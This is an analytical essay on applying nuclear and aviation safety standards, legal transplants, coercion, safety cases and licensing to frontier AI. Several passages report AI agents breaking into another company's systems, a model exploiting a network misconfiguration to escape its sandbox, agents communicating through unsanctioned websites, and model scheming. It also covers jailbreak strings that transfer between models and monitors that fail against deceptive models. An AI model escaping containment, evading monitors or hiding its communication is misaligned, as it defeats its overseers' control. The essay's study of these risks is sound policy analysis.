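# Coercion and Borrowed Safety Standards in AI Regulation

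## What it means to borrow a safety standard and to enforce it by coercion

A safety standard is a stated level of safety together with the accepted way of showing that a product, such as a power station or an aircraft, meets it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have built up such standards for nuclear reactors and airliners, and have set up tighter controls on bomb material, exports of sensitive goods and state secrets. Researchers, legislators and some AI companies now want to apply rules from these fields to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions proposals for an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and for a government programme like the one that built the first atomic bomb. Regulatory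 transfer means taking a rule or institution from one technology or country and applying it to another.

Many of these plans also assume that governments can coerce developers. Coercion means making someone comply through penalties, denial of permission or supplies, seizure or force, or through the threat of these. Events in 2026 cast doubt on the assumption. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while most US federal oversight of AI developers remained voluntary. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its defences. Lorica, a technology commentator, is wary of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely, but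 he would accept binding security requirements for training, along with duties to monitor agents for unauthorised activity and to report serious incidents. He is much less sure about more ambitious proposals, such as a pause on AI systems that improve themselves, because he thinks a ban needs a clear, enforceable definition.

### The four parts of a standard

A speed limit is a simple safety standard. The number on the sign is the target, a calibrated radar reading is the proof, the officer is the inspector and the fine is the sanction. Standards for reactors and aircraft have the same four parts, but each is far more elaborate. The target may be a risk threshold, the level of risk above which the operator must change or stop the activity. The proof may be a test, a calculation or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated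 use in a stated setting. The inspector may be a government agency, a private laboratory or the manufacturer's own engineers under the agency's supervision.

A legislature can quickly copy a safety standard from another field, but it doesn't acquire the means to measure compliance or enforce the standard by doing so. Proposals for AI soon face this problem. Wasil and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, recommend a principle from nuclear regulation called affirmative safety, which requires developers to demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds fixed in advance. The target is clear enough, but it has no effect until engineers and regulators agree on what counts as a demonstration, and nuclear engineers developed their methods of proof for reactors, not for software that learns from data. Lorica raises the same difficulty. He finds it sensible in principle to require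 companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had passed. He doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough.

Borrowing another industry's inspection system can also go wrong. One proposal is to let private firms test AI models, much as credit rating agencies grade bonds. Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top grades. He would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with its own standards and a long practice of studying how products fail. Both models put a private examiner between the company and the public, but they differ in who pays and who writes the test, and those details are easily lost when a proposal is reduced to a slogan. Leaving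 the whole job to the state is also difficult, because agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Stein and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, would have private auditors examine a company's governance and security under public oversight, while a public body evaluates the models themselves where safety is at stake.

### Safety and security

Safety is protection against accidents, and security is protection against adversaries. A regulator can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of thousands of similar pumps. Past failure rates are good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attacks, because a thief or a foreign intelligence service might study the maintenance schedule, choose when to act, and look for weaknesses the records have not yet covered.

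Safety and security also call for different ways of sharing information. Airlines and reactor operators improve by telling one another what went wrong, but a full account of a security hole can help the next intruder, so Lorica leaves open how much companies should publish about incidents with their agents. Even safety knowledge can be sensitive between rivals. Hatz reviews a historical study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding concluded that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing its own secrets.

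Nuclear power safety and civil aviation are mainly civilian safety regimes. Power stations have guards and airports screen passengers, but most of the rules concern pumps, welds, wings and crews. The national security regimes are safeguards, export controls and secrecy. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Export controls prohibit sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without government permission. Anyone who calls for "nuclear-style" regulation of AI therefore has to say which nuclear regime they mean, because accounting for plutonium has little in common with checking a reactor's cooling system.

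Frontier models raise both safety and security problems. A model that gives a hospital bad advice is a safety problem. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a serious security problem because anyone with a copy can run the model. An agent that escapes its test environment is harder to classify. Nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, so it was an accident, but it happened because a capable system searched for a gap, and a clean record in ordinary use would be weak evidence about the next attempt. According to Lorica, OpenAI's remedies included cutting off live internet access, adding layers of isolation and using its strongest models to test those defences, which is a technique from security work. A borrowed safety standard that relied only on failure statistics would probably miss this kind of event.

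### Forms of coercion

The mildest form of coercion is a penalty after the fact, such as a fine, damages or a prison term. It requires no prior approval, but somebody has to trace the harm to a culprit, and the culprit has to be able to pay. Nuclear liability law addresses the problem of payment by channelling liability to the plant's operator, limiting the amount and requiring insurance or a government indemnity. Hatz cites work by Trout that treats these arrangements as a precedent for AI catastrophes. Lorica is unsure how such an insurance market would work when insurers have so little history to price the risk from. He also thinks it would be hard to separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

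Refusing a licence is a stronger form of coercion. Licensing makes an activity illegal until an authority approves it, so the state can refuse permission before anything has gone wrong, and the applicant carries the burden of proof. The authority needs a test it can defend, or its refusals will look arbitrary and its approvals will mean little.

Denying inputs goes further because it can work without the developer's cooperation. A government that controls the sale of advanced chips controls access to compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Sastry and colleagues, as Hatz reports them, argue that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights,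 which has no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine controls on hardware.

The next step up is an ordered shutdown or seizure, in which officials halt a running system or take the equipment. This can work on a data centre inside the country if officials know where it is and what it is doing, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights on someone else's machines. The most extreme form is force between states, which includes sabotage, military attack and the threat of either. Hendrycks and colleagues have built a deterrence theory on such force. They argue that if rival states can all attack one another's critical AI infrastructure, none can safely race for dominance. Hatz places this theory in the tradition of Cold War doctrine.

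These measures are ordered from less to more intrusive, but a more intrusive measure need not be more effective. A fine that a company is sure to pay may change its conduct more than a shutdown power that no minister is willing to use. More intrusive measures do require the state to know and control more. It can fine a company using last year's records, but to shut down a training run it must know about the run while it is happening.

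### What happens to borrowed law

Lawyers have argued for fifty years about whether legal rules can be moved from one society to another. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, started the argument by claiming that societies mostly borrow their laws from one another, so that most law operates in a society very different from the one that first made it. His examples ranged from the ancient Near East to modern New Zealand. One of them, which Mousourakis (2013) retells in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, is a set of rules on married couples' property that spread from the Visigoths across the Iberian Peninsula, then from Spain to California and later to other western states. On Watson's view, lawmakers often pick a foreign rule because it is written down and easy to find, because they have borrowed from the same place before, or because the source has prestige. They may not compare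 the alternatives carefully. This description fits the AI debate well, since many proposals take the IAEA, a well-known agency, as their model.

The legal theorist Pierre Legrand replied that transplants are impossible. He argued that a rule gets its meaning from the community that interprets it, so a rule copied into another country becomes a different rule in the same words. Mousourakis thinks this exaggerates cultural difference, and he notes that Watson never expected a borrowed rule to work just as it had at home. For anyone drafting a regulation, the two positions are closer than they look. Watson showed that borrowing is common and easy, but he and Legrand agree that a rule's wording alone does not determine how it will work.

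Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tried to measure the consequences. They sorted 49 countries by how each had acquired its modern legal system, in most cases during the nineteenth century. Ten were "origins", such as England, France and Germany, which had developed their law largely at home, and the other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its population already knew the basic principles, and 28 of the 39 met neither condition. Japan was a model of adaptation. Early drafts of its civil code followed French law, but the final version drew mainly on German law and left room for local custom. Colombia took over the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. It dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, then brought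 it back at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed theirs.

The study's outcome variable was "legality", meaning how well legal institutions work in practice. Its legality index combined surveys covering 1980 to 1995 on the efficiency of the judiciary, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would expropriate property or repudiate contracts. A regression related the index to the type of transplant, the family of law (English, French, German or Scandinavian) and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. There was no statistically detectable difference between receptive transplants and origins. Unreceptive transplants scored 0.7 of a standard deviation lower, while French law was associated with a drop of 0.48. Through its effect on legality, unreceptive borrowing reduced income per head to a little over a third of what the model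 would otherwise predict, a fall of about 1.0 in the logarithm of income.

The most useful result from Berkowitz and colleagues for regulatory transfer is that countries with much the same law on the books had very different law in practice. When they compared the statutory protection of shareholders and creditors across origin countries, receptive transplants and unreceptive transplants, 19 of 22 comparisons showed no significant difference. They explain this gap by arguing that a rule works when people have a reason to use it and when judges and lawyers understand the concept behind it. In early twentieth-century China, for instance, many firms adopted the label "limited liability company" but remained unincorporated family businesses.

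The numbers deserve some caution. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, and only three of the other 21 countries did not, so very few cases help separate the effect of careless borrowing from whatever else goes with membership. The authors also counted settler colonies such as Australia as receptive, because the migrants brought English law with them, but those colonies differed from others in many ways besides familiarity with the common law. The study compared countries and did not test what happens when a rule moves from one technology to another, although the proposed mechanism, that the people who apply a rule must understand its purpose, seems no less plausible there.

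A later study by Pistor, Keinan and colleagues (2003), *Evolution of Corporate Law and the Transplant Effect*, followed company law in six countries and found that transplanted law often stagnates for long periods and then changes radically, even erratically. That would be a bad pattern for AI regulation, because leading AI products change within months.

### The nuclear analogy as a research tool

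Hatz's review is the fullest survey of what scholars have taken from the nuclear field. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then checked reference lists for more. She included studies that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to cover AI weapons. This left forty-three studies in four problem areas.

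One area of research covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Ord, for example, reads the success of Soviet spies against the bomb project as a warning to AI developers who plan to leave safety research until just before they build something dangerous, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time. A second area covers international security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A third covers international institutions and agreements, and most authors who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also dwell on its limits. The fourth and newest area is domestic safety regulation, which Hatz considers fairly optimistic.

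Critics of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI say the two are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies. Outsiders can hardly detect AI development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful. She argues that scholars also use nuclear history for its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, and for its failures, which can be instructive because the cases differ. Nuclear history also reminds people that statesmen once seriously discussed plans that would sound naive in ordinary times, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities.

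This is a good defence of the analogy as a research tool. It is less useful to a legislator who wants a template, because the differences between AI and nuclear technology then matter in full. The selection of studies may also make the method look slightly better than it is, since the review would have excluded a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. Hatz did not set out to test whether the lessons are correct, and it is hard to see how anyone could test them directly with only one nuclear history to learn from.

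One can examine whether the conditions that made an older safety standard work also hold for frontier models. Courts or agencies need a definition of the hazard that they can apply. Lorica cannot see what would be prohibited by a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. Such a ban might or might not cover a company that uses a coding agent to tidy up its training software. Someone must also be able to measure the hazard, as an insurer would need to do. Inspectors need access to AI companies, which so far they have had largely by invitation, as when Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access like that of its own employees. Finally, a regulator, chip supplier, industry body or another state must be able to stop the activity in time. Once strangers have copied a model's weights, no authority can recall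 them the way an aviation authority can ground an aircraft.

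## Nuclear power licensing: numerical risk limits and safety cases

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States. It can get a construction permit before it starts building and an operating licence before it loads fuel, or, since 1989, apply for a combined licence that covers both. Either way, the applicant writes a long safety analysis report on the site, the design and the accidents the plant must withstand. The NRC's engineers question the report and repeat some of the calculations, an advisory committee of outside experts gives an opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. After the plant opens, NRC inspectors work on the site, and the agency can fine the operator or order it to shut the reactor down.

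Most of the rules behind this review contain no probabilities. They list accidents, such as a break in the largest coolant pipe, and require the designer to show that the plant would survive each one even if an important safety component failed at the same time. They also require several barriers between the radioactive material and the public, an approach engineers call defence in depth. These barriers include the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. These rules specify what to build, but they don't establish how safe the finished plant is. American regulators had approved construction of nearly all the country's current reactors before they adopted a numerical answer to that question.

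### How safe is safe enough

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the wartime bomb project and then on commercial reactors, used accident statistics to work out how much risk a society will accept. He reasoned that people who go on using cars or electricity despite the deaths they cause are accepting that risk for the benefit. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed two limits, which Khlaaf and West (2025) quote in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. The upper limit was a risk of death of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, about the level of the routine risks people accept. The lower was a design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. (The quotation also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times higher, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) Engineers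 can only estimate a reactor's risk by analysing its design, and Starr meant the gap between the limits as a margin for error. A plant built to the target could be ten thousand times more dangerous than its designers believed and still stay within the upper limit.

The weak point in Starr's method is that it treats the risks people put up with as risks they have agreed to. People who live beside a chemical works may not know the risk, or may be unable to move. Psychologists have also found that people object more to risks that they dread, cannot control or did not choose, and a death rate does not reflect those objections. Starr did see acceptance as a political question. Khlaaf and West report that he thought experts in a democracy should only measure the risk and leave others to decide how much of it to accept.

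To check a reactor against such a limit, someone has to estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed and the NRC published in 1975, did this for two American plants using a method called probabilistic risk analysis. Rasmussen's team began with events such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power, traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and estimated the systems' failure rates from the records of their pumps, valves and switches. The team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to this risk than the large pipe break that had been regulators' main concern.

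The study's summary also compared the danger from a hundred reactors to the danger from falling meteorites. A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, the operators misread their instruments, and about half of the core melted. The stuck valve caused the kind of small leak that Rasmussen's team had warned about. The team had been much better at finding the plants' weak points than at quantifying the total risk.

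In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of accidental death and of cancer. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, an online explainer by What is Nuclear, gives the resulting limit for accidental death within a mile of the plant as 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody could observe so small an effect, so the NRC later derived figures that engineers can calculate for the plant itself. According to EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, these are 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radioactivity, and both leave some margin below the health goals. A hundred reactors that only just met the core-damage figure would together average one damaged core per century. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its rules are strict enough, but it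 did not make them licence conditions, so a plant can miss them without breaking the law.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that the calculations describe an ideal plant. Analysts assumed that plants always obeyed the safety rules, although operators reported more than a thousand violations a year, and that designs had no faults, although operators reported hundreds. They treated the reactor vessel as unbreakable even though brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. These assumptions make the calculated risk too low.

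### Two barriers and a shared cause

Analysts also often underestimate the frequency of accidents by assuming that barriers fail independently. Suppose a fault occurs at a plant once every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. Two barriers stand between this fault and an accident, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. A fault tree, which is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, joins the two barriers at an "and" gate because both must fail. If the barriers fail independently, the analyst multiplies 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 to get an accident frequency of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, a year.

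Suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. The barriers might share a power supply, or one technician might have calibrated both wrongly. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each barrier's remaining failures are independent and have a probability of 0.009, so the chance that both barriers fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total chance that both fail is therefore 0.001081, which makes the accident frequency 0.1 × 0.001081, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. The accident has become almost eleven times as frequent, although each barrier alone is as reliable as before. If the accident were core damage, this one sequence would use up the NRC's whole allowance.

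Adding a third barrier of the same kind would hardly help. An independent one would cut the original frequency to 1 in 10 million, but if the shared cause disables all three, the frequency stays at about 1 in 10,000. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the shared cause. Operators have usually discovered shared causes through accidents. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled several of one reactor's emergency cooling systems at once because their cables ran close together. At Fukushima in 2011 a single tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators.

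Shared causes of failure are likely to be more common when the barriers are AI models. A developer may use one model to check another's actions, but if the two had similar training data and methods, they may miss the same problems. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of text designed to bypass the safeguards of small open-weight models also worked on other companies' commercial models. Some barriers also depend on the behaviour of the model they are meant to contain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it. A training flaw that made a model deceptive could therefore both cause a dangerous act and keep the monitor from detecting it.

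The multiplication is even less reliable against an adversary, who can choose when and where to attack. Once an intruder has found a way through a barrier, the barrier may fail every time, and the figure of 1 in 100 no longer applies. A capable agent looking for a way out of its test environment is in much the same position, and agents can also pass on what they learn. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents used more than ten websites for unsanctioned communication in 2026. If one agent tells the others about a gap, their attempts are no longer independent.

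Nuclear engineers guard against a single cause making several barriers fail by using different kinds of barriers, for example by driving one pump with steam and another with electricity. OpenAI now uses layers of isolation in training, such as virtual machines and a network barrier around the whole cluster. These are a step in this direction because none of them depends on the model's honesty. But they all have to hold against the same model, and the models that test them for OpenAI could miss a weakness that a later model finds.

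### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied Three Mile Island, doubted that better barriers could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, where a fault spreads faster than people can diagnose it. Perrow thought the remedies conflict, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Extra safety devices also add parts and interactions. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power because good management could not make it safe enough.

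Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied with studies of organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory suggests. On aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear plant, they found constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. American nuclear operators tried to spread similar habits through an inspection body they founded after Three Mile Island. Scott Sagan then tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's account better. The disagreement is hard to settle because a long period without a disaster can reflect either good organisation or luck.

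Frontier models are complex in Perrow's sense, but they are not always tightly coupled. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so operators cannot simply switch the plant off and leave, but an AI company can stop a training run completely. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from a Chinese technology site, describes a control system that lets OpenAI halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, and says that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the network escape of 20 September. Being able to stop makes a training run more forgiving than a reactor until a model copies itself or sends something outside. The Berkeley remedy is harder to borrow because a carrier crew practises the same landing thousands of times, while an AI company's staff get a new and more capable model every few months.

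### The British safety case

Britain relies less on detailed rules and more on the operator's argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The operator has to argue that the plant is safe at every stage from design to dismantling, and the regulator examines the argument and can withhold permission for the next stage. An operator might typically claim that the reactor will shut down safely after an earthquake, argue that either of two separate systems can shut it down and that they share no power supply, and provide test records, calculations and cable inspections as evidence.

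British law also requires operators to do more than meet a numerical limit. They must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. British regulators have treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death to a member of the public as the highest tolerable level, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to show why it can't reasonably reduce the risk further. This arrangement suits new designs because regulators don't have to write detailed rules for them in advance. It also needs a regulator with enough expertise to find the flaws in a long, confidently written safety case.

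A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Contractors and officials had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had missed the danger largely because they assumed that a type which had flown for decades was safe anyway, a failure that safety engineers call "paper safety".

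### Risk thresholds for frontier models

AI companies have adopted thresholds of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies meant to keep the risks from their most advanced models acceptable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the company must have protections before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and needs protections during development too.

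These are capability thresholds, which differ from Starr's limits because they measure the size of a hazard without measuring the chance of harm. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon is like a measurement of a reactor's heat output, which is a fair guide to how much harm the reactor could do but a poor guide to how likely an accident is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024 that companies should first decide what level of risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They expected companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice because risk estimates for AI are so poor.

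Software engineers already have numerical levels for safety equipment. Khlaaf and West reproduce four "safety integrity levels". A system at the lowest level fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when called upon, and a system at the highest fails between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even taken at face value, the lower rate would only just reach the second-lowest level. It also comes from test scenarios that the researchers chose, and a model might behave differently outside them.

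Starr's figures are poorly suited to a catastrophe that could kill everyone at once. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of human extinction gives each person a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, which is Starr's upper limit. A technology that kills 800,000 of the world's eight billion people every year gives each person the same risk. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally acceptable, and few would accept either. Risk analysts therefore also limit societal risk, meaning the probability of a single event with many deaths. A threshold for AI catastrophe would have to limit societal risk, but regulators have no record of similar events from which to estimate the probability.

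OpenAI's latest proposal tries to get around this difficulty by measuring the model. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate protections each time a model is about to cross one. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's own chief scientist concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. The proposal sets a target and requires a weak form of proof, but it leaves enforcement open, with no inspector or sanction.

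### The dispute over AI safety cases

Safety cases looked like a way to regulate models without agreed numerical risk limits. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended them for both self-regulation and government regulation, but acknowledged that much still had to happen before they could inform decisions. Clymer and colleagues had proposed a similar framework earlier that year, and the British government's AI Security Institute then built sample arguments on it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also added safety cases to their policies.

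Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of borrowing the terms of safety engineering while lowering its thresholds. In established practice, they argue, a society decides how much risk it will tolerate, regulators turn this into a threshold, and a safety case shows that a system meets the threshold in a particular use. Google DeepMind's policy instead used the safety case to help set the threshold. Anthropic used safety cases to support claims such as that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability for it. This leaves developers to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Khlaaf and West find the same change in "red-teaming", which in computer security means staging an attack to test how an organisation detects and responds to intruders, but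 in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful output. They fear that military buyers will hear familiar terms, assume that the familiar tests were done, and approve unsafe systems.

The argument about thresholds is strong whatever the companies' motives. Khlaaf and West also claim that developers and safety researchers use a supposed arms race with China to speed up military adoption. That may describe some companies, but many of the researchers they criticise want AI development to slow down. They also dismiss autonomous misbehaviour as speculative, which is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems, a year after they wrote. They write that democratic deliberation largely set the old nuclear thresholds, which is not quite right. The NRC did consult the public before 1986, but its appointed commissioners adopted the goals after decades of reactor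 licensing without them, so an industry can have binding engineering rules before it agrees on a numerical risk limit.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, accept much of the criticism but want to repair the AI safety case. They point out that its supporters justify it by the success of safety cases in other industries, and that this justification fails if the AI version leaves out the methods behind that success. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed are arguments, made at the end of development, that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing bad enough to prevent it. They reply that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that firing a bird into the engine is only one of many checks. They also object to a sample argument that rests a claim directly on evidence without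 explaining why the evidence supports it, and to a proposal to turn safety cases into fixed rules, which would remove the flexibility that makes them useful.

Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. The developer removes those it can and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named person must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection. In their worked example, the top claim is that a frontier model does not lead to catastrophic impact. They split this claim into two branches, one for deceptive behaviour and one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and support each with evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. Covering all three stages would make it harder to overlook a decision made early in training.

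The repair does not supply the missing threshold. Feakins and colleagues accept arguments in words and think many numerical methods will struggle with such unpredictable systems, so Khlaaf and West could still ask how small the chance of catastrophe must be. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of human extinction would count as an infinite risk in a standard assessment, and suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. It is hard to see how it would, because if the harm is infinite, no further precaution is ever grossly disproportionate, and the developer could never release the model.

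Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing safety cases harms the writers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows that reasoning can suffer in this way. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, but that works only if someone is free to conclude that the system is unsafe.

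OpenAI took up the idea in September 2026, a week after one of its models had got past its network defences. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. Under this proposal, developers would argue for a model's safety before development ends, as Feakins and colleagues had asked. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines leave out deployment.

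The recommendations include penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and monitoring the agents live. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. The run should pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. The managers' performance reviews would take account of the safety case and any incidents. By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage, with possible oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. British reactor operators have internal reviewers too, but an outside regulator can also refuse permission.

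### Proposals for an AI licensing agency

Altman himself asked for an outside regulator in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licensing by an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

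The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, revived the proposal after the 2026 incidents. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, cites the NRC as a precedent and sketches a commission of perhaps five members. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review most of these powers. He leaves open whether the commission should license models, writing "This is not clear." Without that power it would have little in common with the NRC, whose control over the industry begins with requiring permission to build. Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but he thinks the Supreme Court has probably made that impossible. He suggests that a president might publicly promise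 not to remove members without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

OpenAI's request to Congress is also ambiguous on licensing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on the company's behalf for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. According to The Business Times, the request covers testing standards, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates". These gates amount to licensing if a public authority can block deployment, but to a reporting duty if the company only has to carry out the evaluation.

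The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that one developer's regulatory blueprint relied on a new private industry of assessors. It suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there were only about five leading companies to examine. It also found the blueprint vague on liability for severe harm, which would attach consequences to breaches of the other duties. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) connect assessment with liability, drawing on liability rules from nuclear energy and other fields to argue for detailed safety documentation. A court can hardly assign blame for an AI accident, they argue, if nobody outside the company knows what it tested.

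### What strict licensing cost, and how the nuclear standard is changing

Opponents of an AI licensing agency often point to the effects of licensing on nuclear power. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who favoured nuclear energy, argued in 1990 that ever tighter rules had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant. Builders had to tear out and redo finished work when requirements changed, while interest on their loans mounted. Many places burned coal instead of building reactors. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so a rule that blocks a reactor can cause more deaths than it prevents.

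Other researchers attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising labour accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus showed in 2016 that costs had fallen in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar plants, although critics questioned how far their data could be compared between countries. Regulation and indirect expenses overlap as explanations, because the cost of redrawing plans to satisfy a new rule is also counted as an indirect expense. An AI developer would have no construction to redo, but its model would be obsolete before a review lasting several years was finished.

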